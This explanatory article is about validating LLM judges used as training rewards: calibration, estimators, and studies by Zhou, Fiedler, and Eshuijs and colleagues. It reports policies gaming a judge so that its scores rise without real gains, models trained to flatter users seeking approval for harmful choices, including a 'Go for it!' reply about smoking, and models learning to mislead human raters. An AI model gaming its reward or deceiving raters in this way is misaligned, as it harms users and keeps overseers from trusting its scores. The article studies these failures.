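Reusing the ratings that people gave the old model's answers would be cheaper. *Causal Judge Evaluation* explains when this is valid. It treats the judge's score as a surrogate, a cheap measurement that stands in for an expensive one. Suppose people approved of 70% of the old model's answers that the judge scored 8. The score can predict approval of the new model in the same way only if people would also approve of 70% of the new model's answers that score 8.

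For an overall average, the errors only have to cancel out. The paper recommends testing this with about 50 to 200 fresh labels for each model. For win rates, 200 labels would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 10 points.

The team tried this on five versions of Llama models answering 4,961 prompts. They calibrated the judge's scores on the base version's answers and applied that calibration to the other versions. The resulting predictions held for a rerun of the same model, a larger model and a version with different instructions. They failed for a version told to be unhelpful, overrating its answers by 31 points out of 100. With that version excluded, calibration raised the share of 95% intervals around the judge's averages that contained the true value from zero to about 95%.

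This is a fairly easy test, because GPT-5 supplied the "true" ratings instead of people and no model had been trained to score well with the judge. The advertised 14-fold cost saving also depends on labelling only 250 of the base version's answers and reusing those labels for the other four versions, which becomes unsafe after training.

Zhou's maths experiment shows how badly old labels can fail. Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the policy's answers and 20.9% were right. After training, it accepted 93.8%. A developer who had checked only the old answers could use them to estimate the new accuracy in several ways:

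| What the developer assumes has stayed the same | Estimated accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and accuracy | 43% |
| The chance that an accepted or a rejected answer is right | 27% |
| The shares of right and wrong answers that the judge accepts | 92% |
| Nothing: check the new answers against the key | 20% |

Every estimate based on old labels shows an improvement that didn't happen. The 92% comes from a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

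accuracy = (acceptance rate − f) / (1 − m − f),

where f is the judge's false-positive rate and m is the share of right answers it rejects. With the old rates, this is (0.938 − 0.651) / (1 − 0.036 − 0.651), or about 0.92. The old judge accepted 65% of wrong answers, so the formula can explain an acceptance rate of 94% only by assuming that nearly all the new answers are right.

Ordinary differences between models can cause the same problem. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two judges' raw verdicts put it about 12 points behind. Correcting the verdicts with one shared set of labels put it even further behind, by 33.0 and 21.8 points. With labels on each model's own answers, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14 or 15 points. Even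 labels on each model's own answers give a poor estimate when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones.

Fresh labels on the new model's answers can miss some of the judge's errors. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers a judge that underrates some typical, good answers. Training moves the policy away from those answers, so they hardly appear in its new output, and labelling that output doesn't reveal the mistake. The policy that learned to answer "I don't know" about former capitals may be an example. If people rate only its refusals, they won't discover that the judge had been rejecting correct answers. The paper's remedy, envelope sampling, labels answers from a distribution that covers both the answers the judge underrates and those it overrates. The paper also finds that labelling the trained model's answers is enough when the judge overrates rare answers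 all to the same degree. A simple precaution is to include some of the old model's answers in each new round of ratings.

Developers can also make this check during training. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (November 2026) adjusts a judge's probabilities using a small labelled set and uses the adjusted probabilities as the reward. During reinforcement learning, it also measures whether they remain accurate on the policy's own answers. The paper found no earlier method with such rewards that did this.

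### A validation on the right answers

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (April 2026), Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens validated a judge on answers written during training. They trained eleven small models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for harmful choices. Llama 3.1 8B played the users and supplied the reward. A different judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored how harmful the answers were, so a model couldn't look safe merely by satisfying the judge that trained it.

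The three researchers then rated 150 of the models' answers without seeing the judge's scores. Answers from the last third of training were three times as likely to be included in this sample. The judge's agreement with the average of two raters was 0.786, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the third rater's agreement with that average was 0.807. At three minutes each, the 450 ratings would take 22.5 hours.

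Despite the close match, the judge rated some kinds of answers as less harmful than people did. On a five-point scale of harm, it gave answers about risky actions an average of 2.5, compared with 3.3 from people, and therapy conversations 1.7, compared with 2.1. The averages for political answers were nearly equal. Eshuijs and colleagues therefore use the judge to track changes rather than to measure how harmful a model is.

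They also argue that the gap cancels out in their main measure, the difference in harm between answers to vulnerable users and answers to other users. That is true only if the judge underrates harm by the same amount in both groups, and only 8 of the 150 rated answers were to other users, too few to check this. The raters were the paper's own authors, and nobody compared ratings from the judge that supplied the reward with human ratings. The study therefore provides better evidence for its measurements of the trained models than for the training signal.

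### When people are the wrong raters

Human raters can be fooled too. In an example from Eshuijs and colleagues, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to start smoking to stay thin, and a Llama model replies "Go for it!" A user hoping for permission might rate that reply highly. The researchers also cite work showing that models trained on human feedback can learn to mislead people. Fresh human ratings show whether a policy has drifted from what the raters approve of, but the raters may be approving of something harmful or false.

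This is a good reason to choose raters carefully, but it doesn't justify relying on the judge alone. Human ratings let a developer notice when people and the judge disagree about a medical answer, and a doctor can then investigate. Experts are worth paying for when a mistake would be serious and a layperson couldn't spot it. A developer can limit the cost by having crowd raters assess tone and clarity while experts check a random sample of the factual claims.

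Programs are better still when the task has a checkable result, such as a numerical answer or code that must pass tests. They cost little to run, and persuasive writing doesn't affect their results. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* recommends such fixed checks because refining its own judge's instructions failed. But a program checks only what someone thought to test. A policy can pass every test and still write code that nobody can maintain, so people should also read a sample of its output.

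Real outcomes, such as whether a patient recovered or a team kept the code it was given, can reveal things that raters did not foresee and tests did not cover. But they often arrive late and depend on much besides the quality of the answer. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses outcomes from software projects to calibrate judges of code. It treats these outcomes as noisy labels because a team may accept or reject a change for reasons that have little to do with its technical quality. A "teacher" component explains each label to the judge, or withholds the label if it seems unreliable, but nobody has yet independently audited a representative sample of the labels.
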